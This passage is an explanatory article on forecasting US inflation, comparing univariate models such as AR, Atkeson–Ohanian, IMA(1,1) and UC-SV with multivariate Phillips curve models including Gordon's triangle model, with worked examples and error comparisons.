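# Forecasting inflation from its own past or from the wider economy: univariate and multivariate models compared

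## What are the two kinds of model, and how are their forecasts compared?

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. An inflation forecast is an estimate of that rate over a future period, usually the next year or two. Central banks use these forecasts to help set interest rates. Investors, firms setting prices, and unions and employers bargaining over wages also rely on them.

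Univariate statistical models forecast inflation only from past inflation. Multivariate models also use other economic variables, called covariates, such as unemployment, output, import prices or survey answers about expected inflation.

In the United States since the mid-1980s, multivariate models have mostly not forecast inflation better than univariate ones, even though they use more information. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, reviewed fifteen years of published comparisons and ran their own with 192 forecasting procedures. They found that the best univariate model was very hard to beat on average, but that multivariate models did better in some periods.

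### Measuring inflation

Inflation is the growth rate of a price index, which tracks the cost of a collection of goods and services. American forecasters mainly use three indexes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks what urban consumers pay for a representative basket, as BLS's *Consumer Price Index* explains. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the price index for personal consumption expenditures, or PCE deflator, and the GDP deflator, which covers what the economy produces and not just what households buy. BEA's *Prices & Inflation* describes the GDP deflator as very similar to the GDP price index, which includes changes in export prices but not import prices. A jump in the price of imported oil therefore enters the CPI directly, but affects the GDP deflator only if it raises the prices of American products.

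The two consumer indexes usually move together, but CPI inflation has averaged 0.39 percentage points a year more than PCE inflation since 2000, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Measuring the cost of living*. The CPI covers out-of-pocket spending by urban households. The PCE deflator adds rural households and spending on people's behalf, such as Medicare and employers' health insurance, so it gives more weight to health care and less to housing. Its weights also change monthly instead of yearly, so it reflects changes in buying habits sooner, such as when shoppers switch from steak to hamburger. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defines its 2 percent inflation goal in terms of the PCE deflator.

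Both consumer indexes have a headline version that covers everything and a core version that leaves out food and energy because their prices are volatile. Over the year to October 2026, headline PCE inflation was 3.8 percent and core PCE inflation was 3.3 percent, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Stock and Watson forecast five measures: the GDP deflator, and the headline and core versions of the CPI and the PCE deflator. Results in this literature depend to a surprising degree on the inflation measure, years and rival model a study uses.

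Economists usually state a quarter's inflation at an annual rate, meaning the rate that would result if prices went on growing at that pace for a year. In the version of 28 May 2026, FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a series on the St. Louis Fed's data service, put the PCE index at 128.200 for the last quarter of 2025 and 129.634 for the first quarter of 2026. The formula in Stock and Watson takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, which for small changes is close to the proportional change, and multiplies it by 400 (by 100 to get a percentage and by 4 to get a year):

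400 × ln(129.634 / 128.200) = 4.45 percent

Exact compounding would give 4.55. Four-quarter inflation instead compares the index with its level a year before, which was 125.759:

100 × ln(129.634 / 125.759) = 3.03 percent

That figure is also the average of the four annualised quarterly rates it covers: 2.11, 2.74, 2.84 and 4.45 percent. A single quarter can be a poor guide to the year around it. PCE prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), although that quarter fell within the twelve months in which they rose 3.8 percent. Most forecasting contests use a steadier target, average inflation over the next four or eight quarters.

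### What goes into a forecast

Stock and Watson sort forecasting models into four families by what they use to make the forecast. Univariate models belong to the family that uses past inflation. One of the simplest is the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast, named after the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian, which assumes that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four. On the figures above, it would have been 3.03 percent for the year to the first quarter of 2027. An autoregression, or AR model, instead uses a weighted sum of past values.

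A second family is Phillips curve forecasts, which use a measure of economic activity such as unemployment or output growth, usually together with past inflation. A third uses other people's forecasts. These may be explicit, as in a survey of professional forecasters, or implicit in asset prices, as when an economist infers expected inflation from the gap between interest rates on longer and shorter government debt. The last family contains all other models. A typical one, from the 1970s, forecasts inflation from growth in the money supply. Stock and Watson did not track a model from this family as a running example because these models performed so badly.

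This grouping does not quite match the division between univariate and multivariate models. Stock and Watson include in the past-inflation family any model that forecasts one price series from another, or from wages. They therefore group a model that forecasts headline CPI inflation from wage growth with the AR model, although the wage model is strictly multivariate because wages are a covariate.

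Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006), in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, also count four methods, but they put surveys and interest rates in separate groups and have no group for remaining methods. Their split makes sense because surveys forecast best in their tests, while interest-rate models did rather poorly.

### The Phillips curve, the output gap and the NAIRU

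Most of the argument over multivariate models concerns the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips documented that wages in the United Kingdom rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow extended the relation to American data and to prices (Stock and Watson, 2012, *Inflation Forecasting*). The intuition is that employers who cannot find workers bid up wages and pass on the cost, while firms with idle capacity hesitate to raise prices. Modern versions add expected inflation, let prices adjust slowly, and often replace unemployment with another measure of economic activity.

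Stock and Watson found that across six American slumps since 1960, core PCE inflation had fallen by an average of 0.37 percentage points for each point rise in unemployment by the time unemployment peaked. Inflation fell by less in the slumps that began in 2001 and 2007 than in the earlier ones. The average excludes the recession that began in late 1973, when an oil shock at first pushed inflation up.

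To use the relation, a forecaster needs an estimate of the normal level of activity. The output gap is actual output minus the output the economy can sustain without rising inflation, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that prepares economic projections for Congress, calls potential output. The gap is usually given as a percentage of potential output. According to CBO, output above potential risks higher inflation, and inflation generally recedes when a slowdown pulls output below potential. The labour market counterpart of potential output is the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), the unemployment rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. The unemployment gap is the unemployment rate minus the NAIRU. The two gaps move in opposite directions, so a recession brings a negative output gap and a positive unemployment gap.

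Nobody can observe potential output or the NAIRU. CBO estimates the NAIRU from the historical relation between unemployment and changes in inflation. Stock and Watson put the usual margin of error for such estimates at more than one percentage point either way. The margin is widest for the most recent dates, because the later inflation data that would narrow it do not exist yet. If unemployment is 4.5 percent and the NAIRU is estimated at 4.5 percent, plus or minus one point, the unemployment gap could be anywhere from minus one to plus one, and the forecaster does not know whether to expect inflation to rise or fall.

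### Replaying history

A model's in-sample fit, meaning how closely it tracks the data used to estimate it, is a bad guide to how well it will forecast. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make past errors as small as possible, so adding a predictor can never worsen the fit, even if the predictor is pure noise. In a 1995 study that Stock and Watson describe, Stephen Cecchetti tried 18 predictors one at a time and found essentially no relationship between how well a predictor fit in-sample and how well it forecast later on.

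The usual remedy is a pseudo out-of-sample test. The researcher picks a past date, say the end of 1984, chooses and estimates the model using only data up to that date, and forecasts inflation for 1985. The researcher then moves forward one quarter, re-estimates the model and makes the next forecast, repeating this until the end of the sample, and then compares all the forecasts with actual inflation. The errors now reflect most of the problems a real forecaster would have faced, including a badly chosen specification, imprecise weights and relations that shifted, as well as events that nobody could have foreseen.

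The test is only "pseudo" because the researcher already knows the outcomes, and hindsight can influence the forecasts. For example, Diron and Mojon found in 2008 that a constant forecast of 2.0 percent beat both the AR model and the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast for core PCE inflation eight quarters ahead between 1995 and 2007. But they chose 2.0 percent after the fact, at a time when the Federal Reserve had no announced target, so Stock and Watson do not accept the exercise as a pseudo out-of-sample test.

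Researchers have to decide how much past data to use each time they estimate a model. In recursive estimation, the sample always starts at the same date and grows. In rolling estimation, it has a fixed length and drops its oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one. Stock and Watson start their recursive samples in 1953 where the data allow and use ten years for their rolling samples, so a forecast from the end of 1984 would use 128 quarters with recursive estimation and 40 with rolling. The longer sample gives steadier estimates if the economy's workings have stayed the same. If they have changed, the shorter sample drops the data from before the change sooner, but its estimates are noisier.

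Forecasters can use today's data to predict inflation over the next year in two ways. For a direct forecast, they regress inflation over four quarters on what was known at the start of that period, then put today's figures into the estimated equation. For an iterated forecast, they use a model that predicts one quarter ahead and apply it repeatedly, using each forecast to produce the next. Suppose the model predicts that next quarter's inflation will equal 1 plus half of this quarter's, and inflation is now 4 percent. The forecasts for the next four quarters are 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 percent, which average about 2.5 percent.

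Iterating is harder with covariates. If inflation depends on unemployment, the second step needs next quarter's unemployment rate, so the forecaster must model unemployment separately or model the two jointly. Errors in the unemployment forecast then carry over into the inflation forecast. Some researchers have avoided the problem by using a covariate's later values as if the forecaster had known them. A 2000 study by Cecchetti, Chu and Steindel did this with employment, so it too falls short of a pseudo out-of-sample test.

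Agencies also revise their data after first publishing them. BEA first estimated that real GDP, which is output adjusted for price changes, grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. On 25 November it raised that figure to 4.3 percent but left its estimate of PCE inflation for the quarter at 2.1 percent. The same release cut growth in a broader price index, for gross domestic purchases, from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. Revisions to price data can also be tiny. The PCE index for the last quarter of 2025 was 128.214 in the 13 March 2026 version of FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* and 128.200 by late May.

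Real-time data are the figures that were available when a forecast would have been made. Testing on revised data gives a model information that nobody had at the time, which favours multivariate models that rely on GDP and the output gap. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that their own Phillips curve forecasts have this advantage. Its size is unsettled. Ang and colleagues cite Orphanides and van Norden, who found that real-time activity data gave much worse inflation forecasts than revised data, and Bernanke and Boivin, who found that the forecasts were only slightly worse.

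Revisions to GDP may affect the output gap less than revisions to estimates of potential output. Raising one quarter's annualised growth by 0.9 points lifts the level of output by only about 0.2 percent. Estimates of potential output change because what looks like a dip below trend at the time may look years later like a slower trend. Ang and colleagues and Stock and Watson therefore compute their gaps from current and past observations only, though they take those observations from revised data.

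### Scoring the forecasts

The standard measure of forecast accuracy is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. Each error is actual inflation minus the forecast. The researcher squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root, which brings the result back to percentage points. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out and makes large errors count for much more than small ones. The invented example below gives four errors for each of two models.

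| Forecast | Univariate error | Squared | Multivariate error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 1.21 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Average of squares | | 0.915 | | 1.125 |
| RMSE | | 0.96 | | 1.06 |

Relative RMSE is a model's RMSE divided by that of a named benchmark. With the univariate model as the benchmark, the multivariate model's relative RMSE is 1.06 / 0.96, or about 1.11. A figure above 1 means the model was less accurate than the benchmark, in this case by about 11 percent. The multivariate model was closer to actual inflation in three of the four forecasts, but one large error raised its RMSE above the univariate model's. Over the first three forecasts alone, its relative RMSE was 0.42.

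Real comparisons cover longer periods, but they too have few independent errors, because four-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters cover mostly the same months. Stock and Watson point out that the years 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 four-quarter spans that do not overlap, too few to estimate the ratio precisely. They also compute a rolling RMSE from weighted squared errors over the 15 quarters centred on each date. This shows when a model did well and when it failed, but such a short window contains even fewer separate spans. The score also depends on the benchmark. A model can score 0.95 against a weak univariate model and above 1 against a good one.

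Stock and Watson imagine a forecaster who learns that the economy will fall into recession next quarter and that unemployment will jump by two percentage points. A univariate model cannot use this news, so its inflation forecast won't change until inflation itself does. Applying the average from the six slumps would lower the forecast by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Stock and Watson thought the formal evidence of their day favoured ignoring the news, but suspected that a working forecaster would lower the forecast anyway. When would lowering it be right, and could anyone tell beforehand?

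## How can inflation be forecast from its own past alone?

A forecaster who looks only at past inflation has to judge how much of its latest movement will last. A one-point jump should raise the forecast by a full point if all of it will last, and not at all if inflation always returns to 2 percent. Most univariate models fall between these two cases. They differ mainly in how much weight they give the latest quarter and whether that weight can change.

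In the equations below, πₜ is inflation in quarter t at an annual rate, and Δπₜ is its change from the quarter before, πₜ − πₜ₋₁.

### The AR model

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, measure other models against an AR model in changes of inflation. For a forecast of the next four quarters, the equation is

average inflation over the next four quarters − πₜ = c + b₁Δπₜ + b₂Δπₜ₋₁ + … + error

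Regression on past data gives the constant c and the coefficients b. Suppose c is zero and the only coefficient is −0.4. If inflation has just risen from 3 to 5 percent, the forecast is 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.2 percent, so 60 percent of the rise remains.

An equation in changes has no average level that inflation returns to, so a shock can shift inflation permanently. Statisticians call this property a unit root, meaning a root of 1. If the root were 0.85 instead, about half of the shock would be gone after a year. Stock and Watson's 90 percent confidence interval for the root runs from 0.85 to 1.03 for 1984 to 2004, and the interval for 1960 to 1983 is similar. The data are therefore consistent with a unit root but do not establish one.

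The constant can make forecasts drift at long horizons. If it adds 0.1 points to inflation every quarter, the forecast has moved by 1.2 points after three years and keeps moving. Pincheira and Medel (2015) leave the constant out for this reason in *Forecasting Inflation with a Simple and Accurate Benchmark*.

The forecaster also has to choose how many lags, or past changes, to include. Stock and Watson use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs in-sample fit against a charge for every coefficient:

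AIC = ln(average squared residual) + 2 × (number of coefficients) / (number of observations)

In their 2008 tests, Stock and Watson allow between one and six lags. At every forecast date, they choose the number with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC). With 128 quarters of data, another lag has to cut the average squared residual by about 1.6 percent to lower the AIC. With 40 quarters, the cut has to be about 5 percent.

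### The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast

The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast has no coefficients to estimate. If fₜ is the forecast made in quarter t, then

fₜ = (πₜ + πₜ₋₁ + πₜ₋₂ + πₜ₋₃) / 4

In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) introduced a naive benchmark that predicts inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. None of their Phillips curve forecasts beat it. They used it only for the year ahead, but Stock and Watson also use the past year's rate to forecast inflation at other horizons.

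A 4-point spike in inflation that lasts one quarter raises this forecast by 1 point for a year, and then the effect disappears all at once. There is no obvious reason to count a quarter fully for a year and then not at all, so the forecast's success is puzzling. The next model helps to explain this success.

### A trend and a passing disturbance

Suppose inflation is the sum of a trend τ and a passing disturbance η, and the trend moves by a random step ε each quarter:

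πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

A storm that raises food prices for one quarter would be a disturbance. A central bank's growing tolerance of inflation would move the trend. The forecaster sees only the sum of the two. Subtracting the previous quarter's inflation gives

Δπₜ = εₜ + ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁

A disturbance that raises inflation this quarter therefore lowers the next quarter's change by the same amount. This makes successive changes negatively correlated. Changes two or more quarters apart have no term in common, so they are uncorrelated. If v is the variance of the trend steps and w the variance of the disturbances, then

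variance of Δπₜ = v + 2w

covariance of Δπₜ and Δπₜ₋₁ = −w

covariance of changes further apart = 0

The first-order moving average of changes in inflation, or IMA(1,1), has the same pattern:

Δπₜ = aₜ − θaₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is the surprise in quarter t, the part of inflation that past inflation could not predict, and θ is a number between 0 and 1. If the surprises have variance s, the variance of Δπₜ is (1 + θ²)s, its covariance with the previous change is −θs, and all other covariances are zero. The two models therefore match when

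w = θs and v = (1 − θ)²s

The ratio v/w is therefore (1 − θ)²/θ. Movements in the trend dominate when θ is near 0 and are small compared with the disturbances when θ is near 1. For the GDP deflator from 1984 to 2004, Stock and Watson estimate that θ is 0.656 and that the surprises have a standard deviation of 0.753. The formulas then imply standard deviations of (1 − 0.656) × 0.753 = 0.259 for the trend steps and √0.656 × 0.753 = 0.610 for the disturbances, which match the figures they report.

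The forecast follows from the IMA equation. The next change will be aₜ₊₁ − θaₜ. Nobody can predict aₜ₊₁, so the expected change is −θaₜ and the forecast is

fₜ = πₜ − θaₜ

The surprise is inflation minus the previous forecast, so πₜ = fₜ₋₁ + aₜ. Substituting this gives

fₜ = fₜ₋₁ + (1 − θ)aₜ

Each quarter the forecast moves by (1 − θ) times the latest surprise. The same equation can also take the form fₜ = (1 − θ)πₜ + θfₜ₋₁. Replacing fₜ₋₁ with its own formula, then fₜ₋₂ with its own, and so on, gives

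fₜ = (1 − θ)(πₜ + θπₜ₋₁ + θ²πₜ₋₂ + …)

This forecast is an exponentially weighted average of past inflation, in which each quarter counts θ times as much as the one after it. The weights add up to one. The forecast is the same for every future quarter, because all changes in inflation after the next quarter's have an expected value of zero.

Suppose the forecast was 3 percent and inflation turns out to be 7 percent, a surprise of 4 points. With θ = 0.25, the next forecast rises by 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, to 6 percent. With θ = 0.65, it rises by 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points, to 4.4 percent. If inflation then falls back to 3 percent, the forecast is off by 3 points with θ = 0.25 and by 1.4 points with θ = 0.65. If inflation stays at 7 percent, the errors are 1 point and 2.6 points, respectively.

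Stock and Watson estimate θ at about 0.25 for American inflation from 1970 to 1983 and about 0.65 from 1984 to 2004. After each forecast error, a forecaster should therefore have adjusted the next forecast by about three-quarters of the error in the earlier period, but by only about a third in the later one.

### What changed in the mid-1980s

The trend became much steadier. For the GDP deflator, the standard deviation of the trend's quarterly steps fell from 0.91 points in 1960–1983 to 0.26 in 1984–2004, while the standard deviation of the disturbances changed little, from 0.66 to 0.61. Stock and Watson firmly reject equal variance across the two periods for the trend steps, but cannot reject it for the disturbances.

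Forecast errors shrank as a result. In the trend-and-disturbance model, the expected squared error of a four-quarter forecast fell from 1.99 to 0.35. Movements in the trend after the forecast date accounted for 1.57 of the earlier figure and 0.13 of the later one. The actual RMSE of the AR model's year-ahead forecasts fell from 1.89 points in 1970–1983 to 0.62 in 1984–2004. Stock and Watson regard more forward-looking monetary policy as the obvious explanation, but they do not test it against others, such as deeper financial markets or a different run of shocks.

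The change also shows why one AR model with fixed coefficients cannot serve both periods. Written as an autoregression, the IMA(1,1) is

Δπₜ = −θΔπₜ₋₁ − θ²Δπₜ₋₂ − θ³Δπₜ₋₃ − … + aₜ

With θ = 0.25, the coefficients on the first three lags are −0.25, −0.06 and −0.02, so one or two lags are enough. With θ = 0.65, the coefficients shrink more slowly, from −0.65 on the first lag to −0.42, −0.27, −0.18 and −0.12 on the next four. Coefficients that suited the 1970s were much too small in magnitude after 1984.

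Re-estimating the AR model on the latest ten years does not solve the problem. A short AR model omits lags that now matter, while a longer one has more coefficients to estimate from the same 40 quarters, so the estimates are noisier. Small samples also bias the estimates towards zero, especially when the true coefficients are large. A rolling IMA(1,1) avoids most of this because a single parameter, θ, determines the coefficients on all the lags.

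### The UC-SV model

A forecaster can let θ change by letting the two variances change. The UC-SV model keeps the equations for trend and disturbance but gives v and w a value for each quarter:

ln vₜ = ln vₜ₋₁ + random step

ln wₜ = ln wₜ₋₁ + random step

UC stands for unobserved components, the trend and the disturbance, and SV for stochastic volatility, which means that the variances themselves move at random. Using logarithms keeps the variances positive. The model has one setting, γ, the variance of the random steps. Stock and Watson set it to 0.04 in 2008, which gives the steps a standard deviation of 0.2, so each variance typically changes by about 20 percent in a quarter. (Their 2007 paper prints γ as 0.2, the square root of 0.04, and the 2008 paper presents the value as unchanged.)

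If several surprises push inflation in the same direction and inflation does not return to its earlier level, the estimate of v rises and the next surprise changes the forecast more. If surprises keep reversing, the estimate of w rises and the next surprise changes the forecast less. No simple formula gives these estimates, so economists use simulation to find the paths of the trend and the variances that best fit the data. The forecast for every horizon is the estimated trend in the latest quarter.

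Stock and Watson estimated that the implied θ was about 0.4 in the 1950s and 1960s, below 0.25 from 1970 to 1983 and about 0.85 by the end of 2004. At 0.85, a 4-point surprise raises the forecast by only 0.6 points. Their results were almost the same when they allowed the variances to jump occasionally.

An extreme quarter can distort the estimates. *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl* (2025) fits the model to PCE inflation and finds a huge spike in the variance of the disturbances around the 2008 financial crisis. A version that adjusts for outliers has a smaller spike, and its trend moves more during the crisis.

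The latest estimate of the trend is the least certain, as with the NAIRU. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) re-estimated the UC-SV model on CPI inflation every month from December 2020 to November 2023. These monthly estimates of the trend peaked at 10.7 percent in March 2022, whereas the full-sample estimates peaked at 7.3 percent. Anyone using the model at the time would have forecast far too much inflation for the following year.

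### Why the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast worked after 1984

The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast is also a weighted average of past inflation, so its weights can be set beside those of the IMA(1,1).

| Share of the weight (percent) | Atkeson–Ohanian | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.65 | θ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | 25 | 75 | 35 | 15 |
| One quarter earlier | 25 | 19 | 23 | 13 |
| Two quarters earlier | 25 | 5 | 15 | 11 |
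| Three quarters earlier | 25 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| All older quarters | 0 | 0 | 18 | 52 |

With θ = 0.65, recent quarters get slightly more weight than in the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast and older ones still get some, but the two forecasts are usually close. In the earlier PCE example, quarterly rates of 2.11, 2.74, 2.84 and 4.45 percent gave an Atkeson–Ohanian forecast of 3.0 percent. If inflation had been 2.5 percent in every quarter before those four, the forecast would be 3.3 percent with θ = 0.65 and 4.0 percent with θ = 0.25.

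Stock and Watson find that the weights implied by the UC-SV model were close to Atkeson and Ohanian's equal weights from 1984 to 1999, the period Atkeson and Ohanian studied, but not in other periods. In the 1970s, forecasts using equal weights adjusted too slowly to changes in the trend. By 2004, when θ had reached about 0.85, they reacted too much to the latest year of inflation.

The next table gives relative RMSEs for the GDP deflator, with the recursive AR model as the benchmark. Each figure is the square root of a ratio of mean squared errors in Stock and Watson.

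| Model | 1970–83, one quarter ahead | 1970–83, four quarters ahead | 1984–2004, one quarter ahead | 1984–2004, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling AR | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Atkeson–Ohanian | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| IMA(1,1), θ = 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| IMA(1,1), θ = 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rolling IMA(1,1) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| UC-SV | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

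Each fixed θ does well in the period it describes and worse in the other, while the UC-SV model does well in both. The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast beats the AR model only for the year ahead after 1984. Some of these figures overstate the models' accuracy, because Stock and Watson chose γ and the fixed values of θ using the whole sample. The rolling IMA(1,1) did not have this advantage, yet it comes close to the UC-SV model in both periods. The differences are also imprecisely estimated. For example, the ratio of mean squared errors for the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast after 1984 is 0.89 at the four-quarter horizon, with a standard error of 0.18.

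Charles Nelson and William Schwert published an older IMA model in 1977. They estimated its coefficients on monthly CPI data from 1953 to 1971, so its forecasts for later years did not benefit from hindsight. It forecast badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the trend moved much more than it had in their sample. After 1984 the trend became steady again, and in Stock and Watson's comparison the same coefficients gave the best forecast in 11 of 16 combinations of inflation measure and horizon.

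The CPI's quarterly changes do not fit an IMA(1,1) well, and in the 2007 tests the UC-SV model's relative RMSE for forecasts of the CPI a year ahead after 1984 was 1.03, against 0.88 for the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast. The UC-SV model did much better in the 2008 tests, which start from earlier data and divide the years differently. Stock and Watson report that only four of 82 results for other univariate models of the CPI have a lower RMSE than the UC-SV model, and the best of those is just 5 percent lower.

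### Models with a level to return to

None of the models so far assumes that inflation tends to return to a normal level. If a central bank reliably brings inflation back to 2 percent, a forecast should allow for that.

One way is to fit an AR model to the level of inflation instead of its changes, using only data from recent decades. The Cleveland Fed's *Improving Inflation Forecasts in the Medium to Long Term* (2013) describes it as reasonable to estimate a univariate model on only post-1985 data, a period when inflation averaged close to 2 percent. Forecasts from such a model return to that average, so they become inaccurate if the average changes.

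A more flexible model returns to a slowly moving trend. With one lag, it is

πₜ − τₜ = φ(πₜ₋₁ − τₜ) + error

where φ is the share of the gap between inflation and its trend that survives each quarter. If the trend is 2 percent, inflation is 6 percent and φ is 0.8, the forecasts for the next four quarters are 5.2, 4.6, 4.0 and 3.6 percent, which average about 4.4. The UC-SV model, by contrast, forecasts the same rate for every quarter.

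The trend can be an average of past inflation, which keeps the model univariate. The model becomes multivariate if the trend comes from other data, such as the 122 economic indicators that Montes-Galdón uses or the surveys that other economists use. Joshua Chan and co-authors keep the random-walk trend of the UC-SV model but restrict it to a plausible range.

Forecasting a return to an average level helped after the pandemic, when inflation rose far above normal and then fell back. The error ratios in Montes-Galdón imply that, for the year ahead, an AR model with twelve monthly lags had an RMSE about 22 percent below the UC-SV model's and 29 percent below the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast's. The comparison uses 36 overlapping forecasts from a single episode. A seasonal univariate model in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) forecast inflation very well before 2020 but predicted that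 it would stay high while it was falling in 2023 and 2024.

The level seems to matter most at longer horizons. Pincheira and Medel tested ten models without a constant or a fixed mean, including the random walk and the IMA(1,1), on the United States and eleven countries with inflation targets. At short horizons, these models beat thirteen common univariate benchmarks in every country except Colombia, but the results were mixed at longer horizons, up to three years ahead.

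The simplest model with a fixed level of inflation forecasts that same level every period. Diron and Mojon (2008), in *Are inflation targets good inflation forecasts?*, used central banks' announced inflation targets as forecasts for seven countries and the euro area. Eight quarters ahead, the target had a lower RMSE than a random walk, a five-year average and three AR models everywhere except the United Kingdom. Four quarters ahead, it was best only in Canada, Norway and Switzerland, though usually close to the best elsewhere.

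This test is fairer than the American one, in which the constant of 2 percent came from hindsight, because most of the targets were public before the forecasts began. An exception is the euro area, for which Diron and Mojon use 1.9 percent from 2001, although the European Central Bank did not adopt its aim of "below, but close to, 2 percent" until 2003.

In the American test, which Diron and Mojon call purely illustrative, a constant forecast of 2 percent had an RMSE of 0.38 points eight quarters ahead, against 0.45 for the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast. Some observers thought the Federal Reserve was comfortable with inflation anywhere between 1 and 2 percent, so Diron and Mojon also tried the midpoint, 1.5, and got larger errors. (The two error figures they print for 1.5 percent cannot both be right, since a mean absolute error cannot exceed the RMSE, as it does here. Both are larger than the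 figures for 2 percent.)

The objection about hindsight has weakened since January 2012, when the Federal Reserve announced a goal of 2 percent. A forecaster can now use that figure without knowing how inflation will turn out. But a constant forecast of 2 percent for the CPI, made in early 2021, would still have been more than 5 points too low, because inflation over the following year was 7.3 percent, according to Montes-Galdón.

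## How do multivariate models use the rest of the economy?

A multivariate model can change its forecast when unemployment or oil prices jump, before inflation moves, but the forecaster has to choose the covariates and estimate how strongly inflation responds to each. In many models the forecaster must also forecast the covariates.

### Adding unemployment to past inflation

The simplest Phillips curve forecast adds one term to a univariate model:

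average inflation over the next four quarters = inflation over the last four quarters + b(uₜ − u*) + error

Here uₜ is the unemployment rate, u* is the NAIRU and b is a negative number. Suppose b is −0.4, inflation has been 3 percent, unemployment is 6.5 percent and the NAIRU is 4.5 percent. The unemployment gap is 2 points, so the forecast is 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 percent, which is 0.8 points below the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast. If unemployment were at the NAIRU, the two forecasts would be the same.

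The forecaster does not need to know the NAIRU beforehand, because a regression on a constant c and the unemployment rate estimates it as −c/b. In the example, c would be 1.8 and the estimate would be 1.8/0.4 = 4.5.

Stock and Watson use a fuller version, which adds current and past unemployment to their AR model:

average inflation over the next four quarters − πₜ = c + b₁Δπₜ + b₂Δπₜ₋₁ + … + d₁uₜ + d₂uₜ₋₁ + … + error

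Including past unemployment lets the forecast depend on whether unemployment is rising or falling. Suppose the coefficients are −1.0 on this quarter's rate and 0.6 on last quarter's. Their combined effect is −0.4 times the current rate minus 0.6 times the change since last quarter, so at the same unemployment rate, the forecast is lower when unemployment is rising than when it is falling. Phillips noticed a similar pattern in British wages.

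### Gordon's triangle model

Unemployment alone cannot explain years in which inflation and unemployment rise together, as they can after an oil shock. In the late 1970s Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, developed a Phillips curve with separate terms for such shocks. He calls it the triangle model because inflation depends on inertia, demand and supply:

πₜ = past inflation terms + unemployment gap terms + supply shock terms + error

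Gordon (2011), in *The History of the Phillips Curve*, estimates a Phillips curve for PCE inflation from 1962 to 2007. The last column of the table below shows the sum of the coefficients on all the quarters of each variable.

| Term | Quarters included | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation | 24 lags | 1.01 |
| Unemployment gap | Current and 4 lags | −0.56 |
| Relative food and energy prices | Current and 4 lags | 0.89 |
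| Relative import prices | 4 lags | 0.06 |
| Change in the productivity trend | 5 lags | −0.95 |
| Price controls in force | 1971–72 | −1.56 |
| Price controls lifted | 1974–75 | 1.78 |

The lags of inflation go back six years because, Gordon argues, contracts fix many wages and prices in advance and cost increases take time to pass along supply chains. A carmaker, for example, buys thousands of parts from suppliers who buy parts from others. Firms may therefore know that inflation has changed long before they change their own prices. To avoid estimating 24 separate coefficients, Gordon gives the four lags within each year the same coefficient, which leaves six to estimate.

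Other researchers had used only about a year of lags. In *What's Happened to the Phillips Curve?*, Brayton, Roberts and Williams (1999) used a statistical criterion to choose the number of lags and how smoothly the coefficients change from one lag to the next. Their equations for six price indexes had between 10 and 24 lags, and long lags also gave better out-of-sample forecasts than short ones.

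Gordon measures food and energy shocks as headline inflation minus core inflation, and import shocks as import price inflation minus overall inflation. Both measures are zero when these prices rise at the same rate as others. If food and energy keep headline inflation one point above core for five quarters, the food and energy term adds 0.89 points to inflation, and the lags then carry the increase forward. Gordon argues that a rise in the price of oil raises overall inflation because most other prices adjust too slowly to offset it.

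The price-control terms are dummy variables, which are zero except in chosen quarters. They account for the controls that President Nixon imposed in 1971, which held prices down; prices caught up once the controls were lifted. These terms do not help forecast later years, but they keep the controls from distorting the other coefficients.

Leaving out supply shocks also weakens the estimated negative effect of unemployment on inflation, because these shocks raised both in the 1970s. Gordon compares his model with an equation by John Roberts of the Federal Reserve Board that contains only four lags of inflation, the unemployment rate and a constant. The unemployment coefficient is −0.17 in Roberts's equation and −0.56 in Gordon's. (Gordon's table prints −1.17 for Roberts's equation, but only −0.17 fits his discussion and the NAIRU of 7.0 percent he derives from it.)

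The triangle model forecasts prices directly, without a separate equation for wages. A more recent model by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard has separate equations for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run expected inflation. Haskel, Martin and Brandt (2025), in *What explains recent UK inflation?*, estimate a version on British data from 1990 to 2024. With the extra equations, they can trace how a rise in energy prices affects expected inflation and then wages, but they aim to explain past inflation, not to forecast it.

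### Why the coefficients on past inflation sum to one

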